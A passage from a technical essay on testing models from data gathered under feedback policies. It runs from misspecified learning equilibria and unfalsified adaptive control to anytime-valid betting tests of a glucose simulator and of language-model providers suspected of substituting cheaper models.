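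The economist Thomas Sargent studied a central bank in this position to explain the rise and fall of American inflation. A simple version runs as follows. Each year the bank chooses a planned inflation rate a, and actual inflation π differs from it by a random shock. People know the plan and allow for it when they set wages and prices, so only surprises affect unemployment:

u = 5 − (π − a) + noise.

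Unemployment averages 5 percent whatever inflation rate the central bank plans. The bank wrongly believes in a lasting trade-off between unemployment u and inflation π, u = 10 − π + noise, and wants to keep u² + π² small. Given that belief, the best planned inflation rate a is 5 percent, because (10 − a)² + a² is smallest at a = 5. The bank then expects unemployment to average 5 percent, which matches the actual average.

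| Planned inflation | Unemployment the bank expects | Actual average unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |

The agreement in the top row goes beyond averages. With a = 5, the true equation becomes u = 10 − π + noise, which is the bank's equation. A century of data would confirm its slope, intercept and noise size. Yet planning zero inflation would cut the average loss, excluding shocks, from 50 to 25. As long as the plan stays fixed, the data can't separate the underlying level of unemployment from the effect of the plan, just as the tank's record could not separate a from b.

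The opposite mistake also persists. Suppose the trade-off u = 10 − π is real but the bank doesn't believe in it. The bank holds inflation at zero, sees the 10 percent unemployment it expected, and never finds out that it could have had 5 percent inflation and 5 percent unemployment.

A bank can also reach the first error through learning. Suppose it starts at zero inflation, then repeatedly fits a fixed trade-off to the data from its current plan and chooses the best plan for that fit. It first finds u = 5 − π and plans 2.5 percent inflation. Under that plan it finds u = 7.5 − π and plans 3.75 percent, and its later plans continue toward 5 percent. Its unemployment forecasts are too low by 2.5 points after the first change, 1.25 after the second and 0.625 after the third. A test of those forecasts is most powerful early on and loses power as the bank settles into the wrong belief.

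Once the bank is planning 5 percent inflation, planning 4 percent instead would raise its expected loss only from 50 to 52, because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. Its unemployment forecast would then be wrong by a full percentage point. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect this error about 90 percent of the time from nine annual observations. This assumes that people adjust to the new plan at once, and nine years is a long experiment for a central bank.

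Accidental variation may not be enough to test a model. Fudenberg and Levine imagine an international agency that has two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Now and then one government refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other country. The agency's economists see that a country gets no welfare when it refuses, 3 units when both countries grant a monopoly, and 6 when it grants one and the other country refuses. If both refused, the investor would stay and each country would get 4. The data include many refusals by a single country but no joint refusal, which is the observation needed to test the policy.

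Fudenberg and Levine contrast these lasting errors with the kind Robert Lucas warned about, where a false belief leads a government to adopt a bad new policy and the results then show the mistake.

### When the class of models leaves out the truth

The bank that fits a fixed trade-off never considers the true model of the economy, because none of the equations it chooses from includes the plan itself. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) review a general treatment of such cases based on Berk–Nash equilibrium, which they introduced in 2016. The name refers partly to Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that when every model under consideration is wrong, a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the models closest to the truth.

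Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of

log (true probability of the outcome / model's probability of the outcome)

over outcomes drawn from the truth. A pattern of actions is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions. Every action in the pattern must be optimal under the belief, and the belief must put weight only on models with the smallest divergence, averaged over actions in proportion to how often the pattern uses them. The best model therefore depends on the policy as well as on the world.

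*Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends the definition to problems where actions change the situation, with occupancy as the weights. It also proves that the average divergence is zero exactly when the model is right about every combination of situation and action that occurs. If the divergence is positive, each observation adds, on average, to the evidence against the model, and a suitable goodness-of-fit test will eventually detect the error. If it is zero, any such test has no more power than it had against the wrong tank model.

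A self-confirming model has zero divergence by definition, so no fit test on its own data can expose it, but a Berk–Nash model may have a positive divergence. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10, with average sales of 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller assumes that sales fall in a straight line with price, but restricts the line's intercept and slope to ranges that exclude the correct line. If the seller always charges one price, the best-fitting line makes the other look more profitable. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 once in 36 periods on average, and the model predicts sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high one. The model assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1. If that is correct, sales in a typical period at the high price are 4.7 standard deviations below the forecast, and a test that looks at each price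 separately would soon reject the model.

A model class that excludes the truth can still fit the data perfectly, however. Another of their examples is an overconfident worker whose output is (ability + effort) × return + noise. Suppose true ability is 1 and the true return is 2, but the worker is sure that ability is 3 and learns only the return. If effort costs half its square, the worker settles at an effort of 1 and a believed return of 1. The model then predicts an average output of (3 + 1) × 1 = 4, which matches the true average of (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. The divergence is therefore zero, though an effort of 2 would raise the worker's average net payoff from 3.5 to 4. The central bank with its fixed trade-off is in the same position. So a fit test can expose some Berk–Nash equilibria but not others, depending on the remaining divergence rather than on whether the class contains the truth.

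A little randomness in the policy makes zero divergence harder to achieve. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) adds a reward for randomness so that each model has a single best policy, which makes equilibria easier to compute. Such a policy gives every action some probability, and every situation recurs in the paper's setting, so a model with zero divergence must be right about everything. A test may still need a very large record to find an error that affects only rare actions.

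### Which equilibria last

In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) study where a Bayesian learner's actions can settle when its set of models excludes the true one. If its action settles down, the result must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but some equilibria attract learners much more strongly than others. The difference depends on whether the equilibrium is uniformly strict, meaning that its action is the only best choice under every belief confined to the models that best fit the data the action produces. They prove that for any uniformly strict equilibrium, there are starting beliefs from which play converges to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even if the learner is patient and values experiments. Esponda and Pouzo's review gives a converse for problems with finitely many actions and outcomes, showing that only uniformly strict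 equilibria satisfy a slightly stronger notion of stability.

The controller stuck on its safe action fails this requirement. Both of its models fit the safe data equally well, and the risky action is the better choice under one of them. The controller keeps choosing the safe action only because it gets no new evidence. If an engineer forces it to take the risky action enough times, the outcomes will almost certainly lead it back to the true model, and it will keep using that model.

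The overconfident worker's choice of effort is harder to change. If effort can only be 0, 1 or 2 and output has finitely many possible values, an effort of 1 is uniformly strict. Suppose a manager makes the worker put in an effort of 2 one time in ten. The worker's model predicts an output of 5 then, but the average is 6, so a tester has clear evidence of an error. When the worker refits the return to all the data, however, the estimate rises only from 1 to about 1.03, and the best effort is still 1. The forced efforts reveal the error but don't correct the model, because the worker never questions the value it assumes for the worker's ability.

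The seller's price never settles, since neither price is an equilibrium on its own, but Esponda and Pouzo show that the share of periods at the high price converges to 1 in 36. If Sargent's bank gives recent data more weight than old data, it approaches the high-inflation equilibrium, leaves it when chance makes the trade-off look weak, and later returns.

A correct belief can be unstable when another part of the model is wrong. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from Frick, Iijima and Ishii, a person's chance of success is ability × effort plus a base rate, and the person underestimates the base rate. Suppose the person considers two values for ability, 0.2 (the true one) and 0.4, and assumes a base rate of 0.25 when it is really 0.30. At an effort of 0.1, the true success rate is 0.32. The model with the correct ability predicts 0.27 and the model with the inflated ability predicts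 0.29, so the wrong ability fits the data better. In this example, the person makes less effort as they become more certain about their ability, and at low effort the inflated value always fits better. Beliefs near the truth therefore drift away from it, while beliefs near the inflated value tend to stay there. A fit test could catch this error because even the better-fitting model is off by 0.03, but it would need roughly 2,000 trials to do so reliably.

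## Controllers and models ruled out by recorded data

An adaptive controller or a learning central bank adopts the model that best fits the data, but that model can be wrong. Control engineers also use data more modestly, to rule out models and controllers that the data contradict. In 1997, Michael Safonov and T. C. Tsao set out a method for doing this with controllers, which they named unfalsified control. It checks whether a record of a plant's inputs and outputs proves that a candidate controller would fail a performance requirement. The check needs no plant model, and the record may come from a different controller. Safonov's overview page, *Unfalsified Control Theory*, lists design studies on a robot arm, a missile autopilot and the automatic tuning of standard industrial controllers.

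### The command a candidate would have needed

Suppose the candidate sets u = k(r − y), where r is the command, the value that the output y should follow. The record contains u = 1 and y = 2. Solving the controller's equation for r gives the fictitious reference,

r̃ = y + u/k.

If the candidate controller had been in the loop and received this command, it would have produced the recorded input, and the plant would have responded with the recorded output. Suppose the error r − y must be at most 30 percent of the command.

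| Gain k | Fictitious reference | Error | Error as share of command | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% | Ruled out |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 20% | Survives |

In general the share is 1/(2k + 1), so this one observation rules out every positive gain below about 1.17.

If the requirement applies to every command, one failure is enough to reject a candidate. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the gain of 2 has passed only for a command of 2.5. Suppose the plant follows y = 2u until u reaches 1.2, where a valve is fully open. A command of 5 then produces an output of only 2.4, an error of 52 percent.

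### Switching among the survivors

To run this test continuously, an algorithm gives each candidate a cost. A standard choice is the largest value so far of

(energy of u + energy of r̃ − y) / (energy of r̃ + α),

where the energy of a signal is its square added up since the start and α is a small positive constant. The algorithm computes every candidate's cost from the same record. If the active controller's cost exceeds the lowest cost by more than a margin ε, the algorithm switches to the candidate with the lowest cost. This margin is called hysteresis, and it guarantees that the switching ends. Costs never fall, so a controller's own cost must rise by more than ε during each spell in the loop before the algorithm drops it. If one candidate's cost never exceeds M, the algorithm can adopt each candidate at most about M/ε + 1 times.

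The final controller must also be a good one. *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems* (Wang, Paul and colleagues, 2005) defines the property this requires. A cost is cost-detectable if, whatever the plant, the final controller's cost stays bounded exactly when the record shows no instability. The paper proves that ratios of this kind qualify if a stable calculation can recover each candidate's fictitious reference from u and y. The switched system is then stable whenever at least one candidate can stabilize the plant. Cheong's *Unfalsified Adaptive Control With Weak Cost-detectability* later allowed more cost functions by requiring only that a bounded final cost imply stability, not the converse.

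The theorem covers the final controller, but the ones the algorithm tries before it can do a lot of damage. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon demonstrate this in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control* (2007) on the plant dy/dt = y + u. The controller u = 2(r − y) stabilizes the plant, while under u = 0.5(r − y) deviations grow like e^(t/2). They start with the stabilizing controller, no noise, and a sine wave of amplitude 1 as the command r. If the algorithm may switch every five seconds, it switches to the destabilizing controller at the first opportunity and switches away five seconds later. If it may switch every second, it uses the destabilizing controller twice, for seven seconds in total.

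| Initial state (switching every 5 s) | Seconds under the bad controller | Largest control signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 20 | 7,483 |
| 120 | 35 | 1,228,000 |

No limit fixed in advance covers every initial state. *Safe Adaptive Switching Control* (Stefanovic and Safonov, 2008) restates the theory and describes the goal as finding an "asymptotically optimal, stabilizing controller", which again concerns where the search ends. Dehghani and colleagues concede that other algorithms may do no better if they also assume nothing about the plant.

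The tank from the first section shows why the bad controller looks good before it is used. The tank runs under the controller u = −0.7x, with a command of zero. For a candidate gain of 0.1, the fictitious reference is x + u/0.1 = −6x. This reference opposes every deviation, so it supplies the feedback that the candidate lacks. The candidate's cost therefore stays below 1.4 however long the record is, although the tank would be unstable if the candidate controlled it. Wonghong and Engell give the general reason in *Application of a New Scheme for Adaptive Unfalsified Control to a CSTR* (2008): the fictitious reference of a destabilizing candidate never excites the growing motion that would reveal the instability.

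Noise makes the comparison worse. For the good controller, whose gain is 0.7, the fictitious reference equals the real command, which is zero, while noise keeps x and u changing. Its cost therefore grows without limit, and the algorithm eventually replaces the good controller with the bad one. Wang and colleagues set noise to zero when they describe the algorithm.

### Simulating the new loop from old data

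If the plant is linear, the fictitious-reference test leaves much of the information in the record unused. Markovsky, in *Unfalsified control of linear time-invariant systems*, shows this for the plant dy/dt = u with the controller u = k(r − y). The requirement limits the combined energy of the error and the input to a multiple of the command's energy. If the multiple is 5, gains above 0 and up to 2 meet the requirement. Suppose the record is the response to a unit step under a gain of 1. The fictitious reference for every candidate settles at 1, so the reference's energy keeps growing, while the energies of the error and the input level off. The ratio of their combined energy to the reference's energy tends to zero as the record gets longer, so every candidate passes if the record is long enough.

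That result depends on judging the record as a whole. If we check the ratio at every moment, as the switching algorithm does, a gain of 3 fails at once because its ratio starts at 10. But a gain of −1 still passes, because its ratio never rises above about 4.3. That gain pushes the output the wrong way and makes the loop unstable.

Markovsky instead simulates the candidate's loop directly from the data. In a linear plant, any weighted sum of recorded responses is also a possible response. Suppose the tank has no noise and the record includes one probe, an extra 0.6 added to the action.

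| | x | u | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move under gain 0.7 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Move with the probe | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Half the ordinary move plus the probed move | 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

The bottom row shows that a gain of 0.1 would make the deviation grow by 10 percent at x = 1, though nobody has run that gain or estimated a and b. Without the probe, the move from 0.5 would be exactly half the move from 1, and no combination of the two would give u = −0.1 at x = 1.

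Markovsky does the same with whole stretches of data and any chosen command. In one example, 50 samples recorded under one gain yield the ten-step response under five times that gain. He proves that the method finds every possible response and no others if the data are free of noise, the plant is linear and controllable (its inputs can steer it to any state), and the recorded input is persistently exciting of a high enough order. With noisy data, the computed response is approximate.

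Wonghong and Engell keep the switching algorithm but correct its cost function. They use the fictitious reference and the fictitious error to estimate how the error in a candidate controller's loop would depend on the command, then apply this estimate to the command the plant actually received. The estimate needs data recorded under one fixed controller for about as long as the loop takes to settle. It also needs enough excitation, so in their simulated chemical reactor they search for new controllers only after a set-point change. In the same simulation, the first of nine controllers stayed in the loop at a set-point where another would have done better, because the difference in cost was smaller than the hysteresis margin.

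### A model as a set of allowed explanations

Model invalidation applies the same logic to world models. Roy Smith and John Doyle introduced it to robust control in 1989, and Kameshwar Poolla and colleagues gave a version for ordinary time records in 1992. A robust control model specifies a range of uncertainty and a bound on the noise. Recorded data invalidate the model if no combination of uncertainty and noise within those limits could have produced them. Testing this is a feasibility problem, a search for any values that satisfy all the constraints rather than for the best fit.

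Suppose an engineer models the tank as

x' = ax + 0.5u + w, with a fixed number a between 0.7 and 1.1 and |w| ≤ 0.1.

The true tank has a = 1.2 and an action strength of 1. It makes three moves from x = 1, and for simplicity the real noise is zero each time.

| Action u | Next x | Values of a that can explain the move |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 to 1.10 |

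The model can fit each move separately. Values from 0.90 to 0.95 fit both of the first two moves, but no value fits all three, so the record rules out the model.

After two moves, the data seemed to determine a to within 0.05, and every surviving model predicted that the tank would be stable at a gain of 0.1. Both the range and the prediction were wrong, because the range had narrowed around a value of a that compensated for the wrong action strength. Unless the original set contained an accurate model, having few survivors is not evidence that any of them is accurate.

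The test rules out the equation and its bounds only as a combination. If we raise the noise bound to 0.15, a = 1 explains all three moves. If we let a vary from step to step, each move can have its own value, and the model again fits the data. The test therefore doesn't show whether the equation is wrong or the bounds are too tight. When the bounds hold, a correct model never causes an alarm, whereas a statistical test allows a small rate of false alarms. Engineers can choose generous bounds to make sure they hold, but the test is then less likely to detect a wrong model.

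Data from a quiet closed loop rules out little, for two reasons. First, as long as the gain stays at 0.7, a = 0.85 is consistent with every move the tank can make, provided the real noise stays within the bound. Second, good control keeps deviations small, and moves from smaller deviations rule out fewer values of a. A noiseless move from a deviation x is consistent with any a within 0.1/|x| of 0.85. At x = 1, that excludes much of the permitted range, but at x = 0.1 it excludes nothing.

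An engineer whose model is consistent with such a record can keep using it to forecast the tank under the present controller. A new controller must work for every model consistent with the record, and the engineer needs some reason from outside the record to believe that one of those models is correct.

### When nobody has an equation

Model invalidation can also start from old data instead of an equation. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) assumes only that the outcomes of two situations differ by at most L times the distance between the situations. Each old observation then limits what can happen near it. Suppose L = 2, there is no noise, and the system once moved from 1 to 0.5. From 1.1, its next value must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. From 3, its next value can be anywhere between −3.5 and 4.5, so a test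 there has almost no power.

Given a new trajectory, the test searches for noise values that would keep it within the limits set by all the old observations. With a suitable measure of distance, this is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. If there is no solution, the new trajectory did not come from the old system. If there is one, the trajectory may still have come from a different system, because the limits allow behavior that the old system can't produce. Dropping old observations speeds up the search but widens the limits. If L is too small, the test can reject a trajectory from the unchanged system. When L is unknown, Jin and colleagues estimate it from the data.

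Their 2020 model predicts the next output from past outputs and leaves out the actions, so a change of gain could cause a false alarm. Jin, Baharisangari and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Model Discrimination of Switched Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Inference*, include the actions and cover systems that switch between several modes of behavior. Given two models, they also compute how long a record must be to guarantee that it distinguishes the two models, if any length is enough. For the two tank models in the first section, no length is enough while the gain stays at 0.7.

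### Approving a new controller under the old one

An operator replacing a working controller needs to know, preferably before installing the new one, whether it will keep the plant stable. In *Verifying stabilizing controllers via closed-loop noisy data* (2007), Dehghani, Anderson and colleagues check this with an experiment in which the old controller keeps the plant safe throughout. They again compute the command that the candidate would have needed, but examine how that computed command responds to the real one.

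The plant is again dy/dt = y + u, now with the old controller u = r − 2y. To produce the same data, a candidate controller u = r − cy would have needed the command z = u + cy. When r steps from 0 to 1, z jumps to 1. As y settles at 1 and u at −1, z settles at c − 1, which is 2 for c = 3 and −0.5 for c = 0.5. A candidate whose final z is zero or negative would not stabilize the plant. Data from one step under the old controller therefore rule out the feedback gain of 0.5 that the switching algorithm had inserted in the earlier example.

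A positive final value doesn't prove stability, because some instabilities, such as a growing oscillation, leave the sign unchanged. The fuller test uses the frequency response T from r to z. Every unstable pole of the candidate's loop is a zero of T, and such zeros change the phase of T between zero and infinite frequency. The candidate stabilizes the plant exactly when T is nonzero at every frequency and the net phase change is zero.

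The engineer doesn't have to measure every frequency, because with a suitable scaling T approaches 1 at high frequencies. Measurement can stop at a frequency beyond which |T − 1| stays below 1. Rounding the phase there to the nearest full turn gives the phase at infinite frequency. *Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data* (Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues, 2009) reports that in one example, errors of about 3 decibels in magnitude and 30 degrees in phase would not have changed the test's result. It also shows that a smaller change of controller keeps T closer to 1, which leaves fewer frequencies to measure.

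Dehghani, Anderson and Kennedy, in *Practical Novel Tests for Ensuring Safe Adaptive Control* (2008), try both tests on a simulated plant. For one candidate, the final value was −0.0711, and the true loop did have an unstable pole, at 0.0136 per second. Deviations would have doubled only about every 51 seconds, so a short trial might have looked normal. For another candidate, the final value was 4.74. The phase was −36.7 degrees at 0.691 radians per second, the frequency where measurement could stop. That phase rounds to zero turns and matches the phase at zero frequency, so the test correctly approved the controller.

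Such an approval is stronger than a failure to invalidate, because it proves that the new loop is stable, provided that the plant is linear and doesn't change, the old controller is known and stabilizes it, and the command can be varied freely. Disturbances that die out don't affect the final value in the step test, but a lasting one can. In the example with c = 0.5, a constant load of −1 on the plant moves the final value from −0.5 to 1, and the bad controller passes unless the engineer subtracts the pre-step value of z.

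## A glucose simulator tested during an adaptive insulin trial

The tests in the last section rely on linear equations or firm bounds on noise, and neither is available for the glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes. Glucose changes with meals, insulin and random variation in how the body absorbs both. Glucose simulators also contain hidden variables, so an analyst cannot write down the probability of a given day's readings and can only run the simulator again to generate another random day. The US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless accepted the UVA/Padova simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control, according to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*.

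*Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) tests a glucose simulator during a trial that keeps moving patients between dosing strategies. The trial's reassignment rule is a policy, since each patient's strategy depends on earlier results. The analysts want to check the evidence after every patient-day and stop as soon as it is strong. An ordinary test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if they look once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When Bortolato recomputed a t-test (a standard comparison of averages) after every patient-day, the test rejected a correct simulator in 46 percent of trials.

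### A fair bet on every outcome

Alternatively, the tester can bet against the model. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and stakes it on each new outcome, at odds that would be fair if the model were right. In that case, each bet would multiply the capital by a factor that averages at most 1. The alarm goes off when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate α of 5 percent.

The 2022 survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* traces the guarantee to a theorem by Jean Ville about gamblers. If the model is right, a tester who stops betting once their capital reaches 20 has an expected capital of at most 1, however long the game lasts. If more than 5 percent of games reached 20, those games alone would push the average above 1. So the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent, no matter how often the tester looks.

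Bortolato's null hypothesis is that at every step t,

Qₜ(next outcome | history, action) = Pₜ(next outcome | history, action),

where Q is the real patient's response and P is the simulator's. It covers the responses to the actions actually taken and leaves open how the trial chooses them.

To place a bet, the tester runs the simulator M times from the patient's current state, under the strategy the patient is actually on. The tester also needs a score T, a positive number for every possible outcome, which should be high where real outcomes seem more common than simulated ones. The bet multiplies the capital by

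E = (M + 1) × T(real outcome) / (sum of T over the real outcome and the M simulated ones).

For example, if three simulations score 1, 2 and 1 and the real outcome scores 4, the real outcome has half of the total score. The capital therefore grows by a factor of 4 × 4/8 = 2.

If the simulator is right, the real outcome is another draw from the distribution that produced the other three, so each of the four is equally likely to be the real one. The possible factors are 2, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which average 1. The same argument works for any M and any score, because the shares of the total always add up to 1. It also works after any history and any action, so the capital's expected value never rises and Ville's theorem applies. The policy may use all past data, including the tester's capital. The score only has to be fixed before the real outcome arrives.

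In practice, the score comes from a classifier that learns to tell earlier real outcomes from simulated ones. A bad classifier makes the test slower but no less valid. In one of Bortolato's simulations, using an overfitted classifier's output directly as the bet gave a false alarm rate of 59 percent. Dividing by the total score, as above, lowered the rate to 3 percent, and the test had an 84 percent chance of detecting a wrong simulator within 500 steps. With a better-behaved classifier, the test detected it 99 percent of the time.

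### Simulating an action that nobody took

The guarantee holds only if the simulator is run under the same dose the patient receives. Suppose dose A keeps glucose in range on 90 percent of days and dose B on 50 percent, and the simulator has both figures right. If the trial has settled on dose A but the tester runs the simulator under a dose picked at random, about 90 percent of real days will be in range but only 70 percent of simulated days, so the simulator will look wrong even though it is accurate.

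The likelihood-ratio score is 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 for a day in range and 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 for a day out of range. With many simulations per day, the expected factor is

0.9 × 1.29 + 0.1 × 0.33 ≈ 1.19.

The bet now favors the tester, although the simulator has no error. Bortolato proves that for this kind of score the expected factor tends to 1 + χ² as M grows, where χ² is the sum, over outcomes, of

(probability under the action taken − probability in the simulations)² / probability in the simulations.

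Here χ² is 0.04/0.7 + 0.04/0.3 ≈ 0.19. The logarithm of the capital grows each day by the average logarithm of the factor, about 0.116, so a false alarm occurs after roughly log(20)/0.116 ≈ 26 days.

In general, the capital grows exponentially and a false alarm is certain if the policy settles on one action, the score keeps favoring that action's outcomes, there are enough simulations per step, and the stakes are cautious enough. The careless tester has detected a policy-induced shift, because the trial uses dose A more often than the simulations do. Bortolato demonstrates this with Thompson sampling, a rule that picks each of three options with the current probability that it is the best. Simulating a random option led to a false alarm in all 400 runs, compared with 2.8 percent of runs when simulating the chosen option.

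### Two percent false alarms against 95

The insulin trial is a computer experiment. Bortolato draws the participants from simglucose, an open-source version of the UVA/Padova model, and so can make the simulator being tested exactly right or wrong in a known way. The trial compares a control strategy with four variants in three stages. Fifty new participants join at each stage, and everyone enrolled so far contributes one more day, for a total of 150 participants and 300 participant-days. After each of the first two stages, the trial drops variants that do poorly against the control and moves their participants to the best remaining variant. The outcome is the share of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

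Participants keep their physiological state from one day to the next, so a moved participant still carries the effects of the old strategy. The simulator must therefore start from that state as well as use the right strategy. With a correct simulator and 16 simulations per participant-day, 100 repetitions of the trial gave these results:

| How the tester runs the simulator | Trials with a false alarm |
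|---|---|
| From the participant's current state, under the assigned strategy | 2% |
| From rest, under the assigned strategy | 95% |
| From rest, under a random strategy | 100% |

*Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) develops a similar idea for digital twins, which are simulators matched to a particular real system. The method holds part of the recorded input fixed, simulates the rest and compares the outputs. Its tests use a fixed sample size, so they don't allow for continuous monitoring.

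Bortolato then runs trials in which the simulator is wrong. When the participants' insulin sensitivity is 25 percent lower than in the simulator, the test raises an alarm in every trial, after a median of four participant-days. In a subtler case, participants on the two variants with larger mealtime doses, "aggressive" and "intensified", eat an unreported bedtime snack. The test detects this in 99 percent of trials, after a median of 32 participant-days.

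The snack also changes the trial by protecting people on the intensified variant from low glucose at night. With the snack, that variant stays in until the end in 93 percent of trials instead of 27 percent. Without the test, researchers might credit the dosing strategy with a benefit that partly comes from food.

All of this uses the participants' true state, which a real clinic would have to estimate from glucose and insulin records. Using a single best guess breaks the guarantee. If the guess makes the simulated outcomes differ from the real ones by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of δ at every step, a correct simulator can eventually trigger an alarm, though not much before log(1/α)/δ steps. With δ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, that is about 300 steps, the length of the whole trial. Drawing the starting state from its exact probability distribution given the record would keep the guarantee, but that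 distribution is usually too hard to compute for a complicated physiological model.

### Power depends on where the policy goes

Validity holds for every policy, but power does not. With many simulations, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

KL(real ‖ simulator) − KL(real ‖ forecast)

per observation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the forecast is the simulator's distribution reweighted by the score. The first term is the information that one outcome carries against the simulator, and the second is what the tester loses by not knowing the truth. Using only M simulations keeps about M/(M + 1) of this growth when the simulator's error is small, so one simulation per outcome roughly doubles the time to an alarm compared with a very large number, while 16 cost about 6 percent of the growth.

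How much information the record as a whole carries depends on the occupancy. Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, study systems that move at random among finitely many situations and keep returning to all of them. They prove a lower limit on the expected time to an alarm for any test that keeps its false-alarm rate below α and is sure to detect the error eventually. Under a fixed policy, we can treat each pair of situation and action as one situation in their theorem. The policy's own probabilities then cancel, and for small α the limit is about log(1/α)/D, where

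D = sum over situations s and actions a of occupancy(s, a) × KL(real response ‖ model's response).

This is the average divergence that Esponda and Pouzo use to define their equilibria, so it determines both which wrong model a learner settles on and how long a tester needs to detect the error. Suppose a model is wrong about only one action, with a divergence of 0.1 each time the policy takes it. If the policy takes that action half the time, a test at α = 0.05 needs about 60 steps. If the policy takes it 1 percent of the time, the test needs about 3,000 steps, and if the policy never takes it, the test can't detect the error.

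To find where the simulator fails in the insulin trial, Bortolato runs a separate bet for each strategy and combines the bets with a procedure that limits the expected share of wrongly flagged strategies. Participants on both affected variants eat the same snack, but the test flags the intensified variant in 99 percent of trials and the aggressive one in only 64 percent, because the trial usually drops the aggressive variant after about ten participant-days.

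Bortolato states that the test cannot detect a simulator's failures under actions that the policy never chooses. The wrong tank model from the first section is an extreme case. While the gain stays at 0.7, D is zero, so no fair bet against the model has any expected growth.

The limit matters for insulin because people already use simulators to choose new doses. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* describes a six-month randomised trial that used digital twins of individual patients to adjust their automated insulin delivery every two weeks. The adjustments improved the patients' glucose control. New settings may lead to doses that a patient's record doesn't contain, so for twins based on neural networks, the paper uses physiological constraints to check whether the simulated response to a change is plausible. This check can rule out absurd responses, but it depends on outside knowledge of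 physiology and can't replace observations of the new dose.

A test can also be weakened if the model was right for a long time before the world changed, because unsuccessful bets may have used up most of the capital. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, deal with this by starting a new bet at every step and adding up the results. The simplest version guarantees a long average wait before a false alarm, which is weaker than guaranteeing a small probability of ever having one.

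### Choosing prompts to expose a substitute

Since the guarantee holds for any policy, a tester who controls the actions can choose them to gather evidence quickly. Bortolato tries this on language models offered through an online interface, where the provider advertises one model but may secretly answer some queries with a cheaper one. The auditor's copy of the advertised model serves as the simulator, and the prompt is the action. For each prompt, the auditor generates eight replies locally and bets on how the provider's reply differs from them.

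The four prompts ask for random digits, a number from 1 to 100, a color, or a series of coin flips. The auditor detects a substitute by a change in how often each reply occurs. It picks the prompt with the highest total of average growth so far and a bonus that shrinks as the prompt is used, but sends each prompt at least a tenth of the time. The replies come from real models, while Bortolato simulates the provider's choice of which queries go to the substitute.

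Choosing prompts this way reduced the median number of queries before an alarm by 8 to 61 percent compared with picking them at random. The 61 percent reduction, from 59 queries to 23, came from a score trained beforehand on replies from a suspected substitute, when the provider sent half of the color and number queries to a smaller model. Scores that learned during the audit needed more queries. One of them reduced the median from 219 to 119 when the substitute was a lower-precision copy of the advertised model.

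A score pretrained on one suspected alternative can miss others. When the provider instead made the advertised model favor its most common replies, the pretrained score never raised an alarm, while the scores that learned during the audit raised one in every run, after a median of 78 to 130 queries. Actions must match here too, so the provider's reply has to be compared with local replies to the same prompt. Using local replies to a random prompt led to a false alarm in every run.

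The prompts are probes, and testers can use them freely because a strange question harms nobody. A doctor can't assign doses just to find a simulator's weak spots, and engineers who send test signals into machinery to find physical faults have to limit how much the signals disturb it.

Even an auditor who can choose any action learns little from finding no failures if the actions are poorly chosen. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, analyze audits that search for groups of inputs on which an AI system performs below a threshold. They set up a second bet, against the claim that the auditor's strategy will eventually find such a group. If the bet wins, the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that, in the limit of a large budget, passing also certifies the system as a whole if the strategy is sure to converge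 on a failing group whenever one exists.

### Models that allow a range of probabilities

A model learned from finite data is almost never exactly right, so a test with enough data will reject it even if the error is harmless. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore monitor models that give a range for each probability in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026). A bet is fair only if its expected factor is at most 1 for every probability in the range, so an alarm means that the whole range is probably wrong.

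The main example is a walk along a line of cells. The agent chooses left or right but sometimes slips in the opposite direction. In the model, the probability of a successful move is between 0.65 and 0.85. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so the probability is 0.95 for rightward moves and 0.55 for leftward moves.

Suppose the agent always chooses right, and the tester's bet multiplies the capital by 1.1 after a success and 0.4 after a slip. The most favorable probability in the model's range is 0.85, which gives an expected factor of 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. In the real wind, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

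0.95 × log(1.1) + 0.05 × log(0.4) ≈ 0.045

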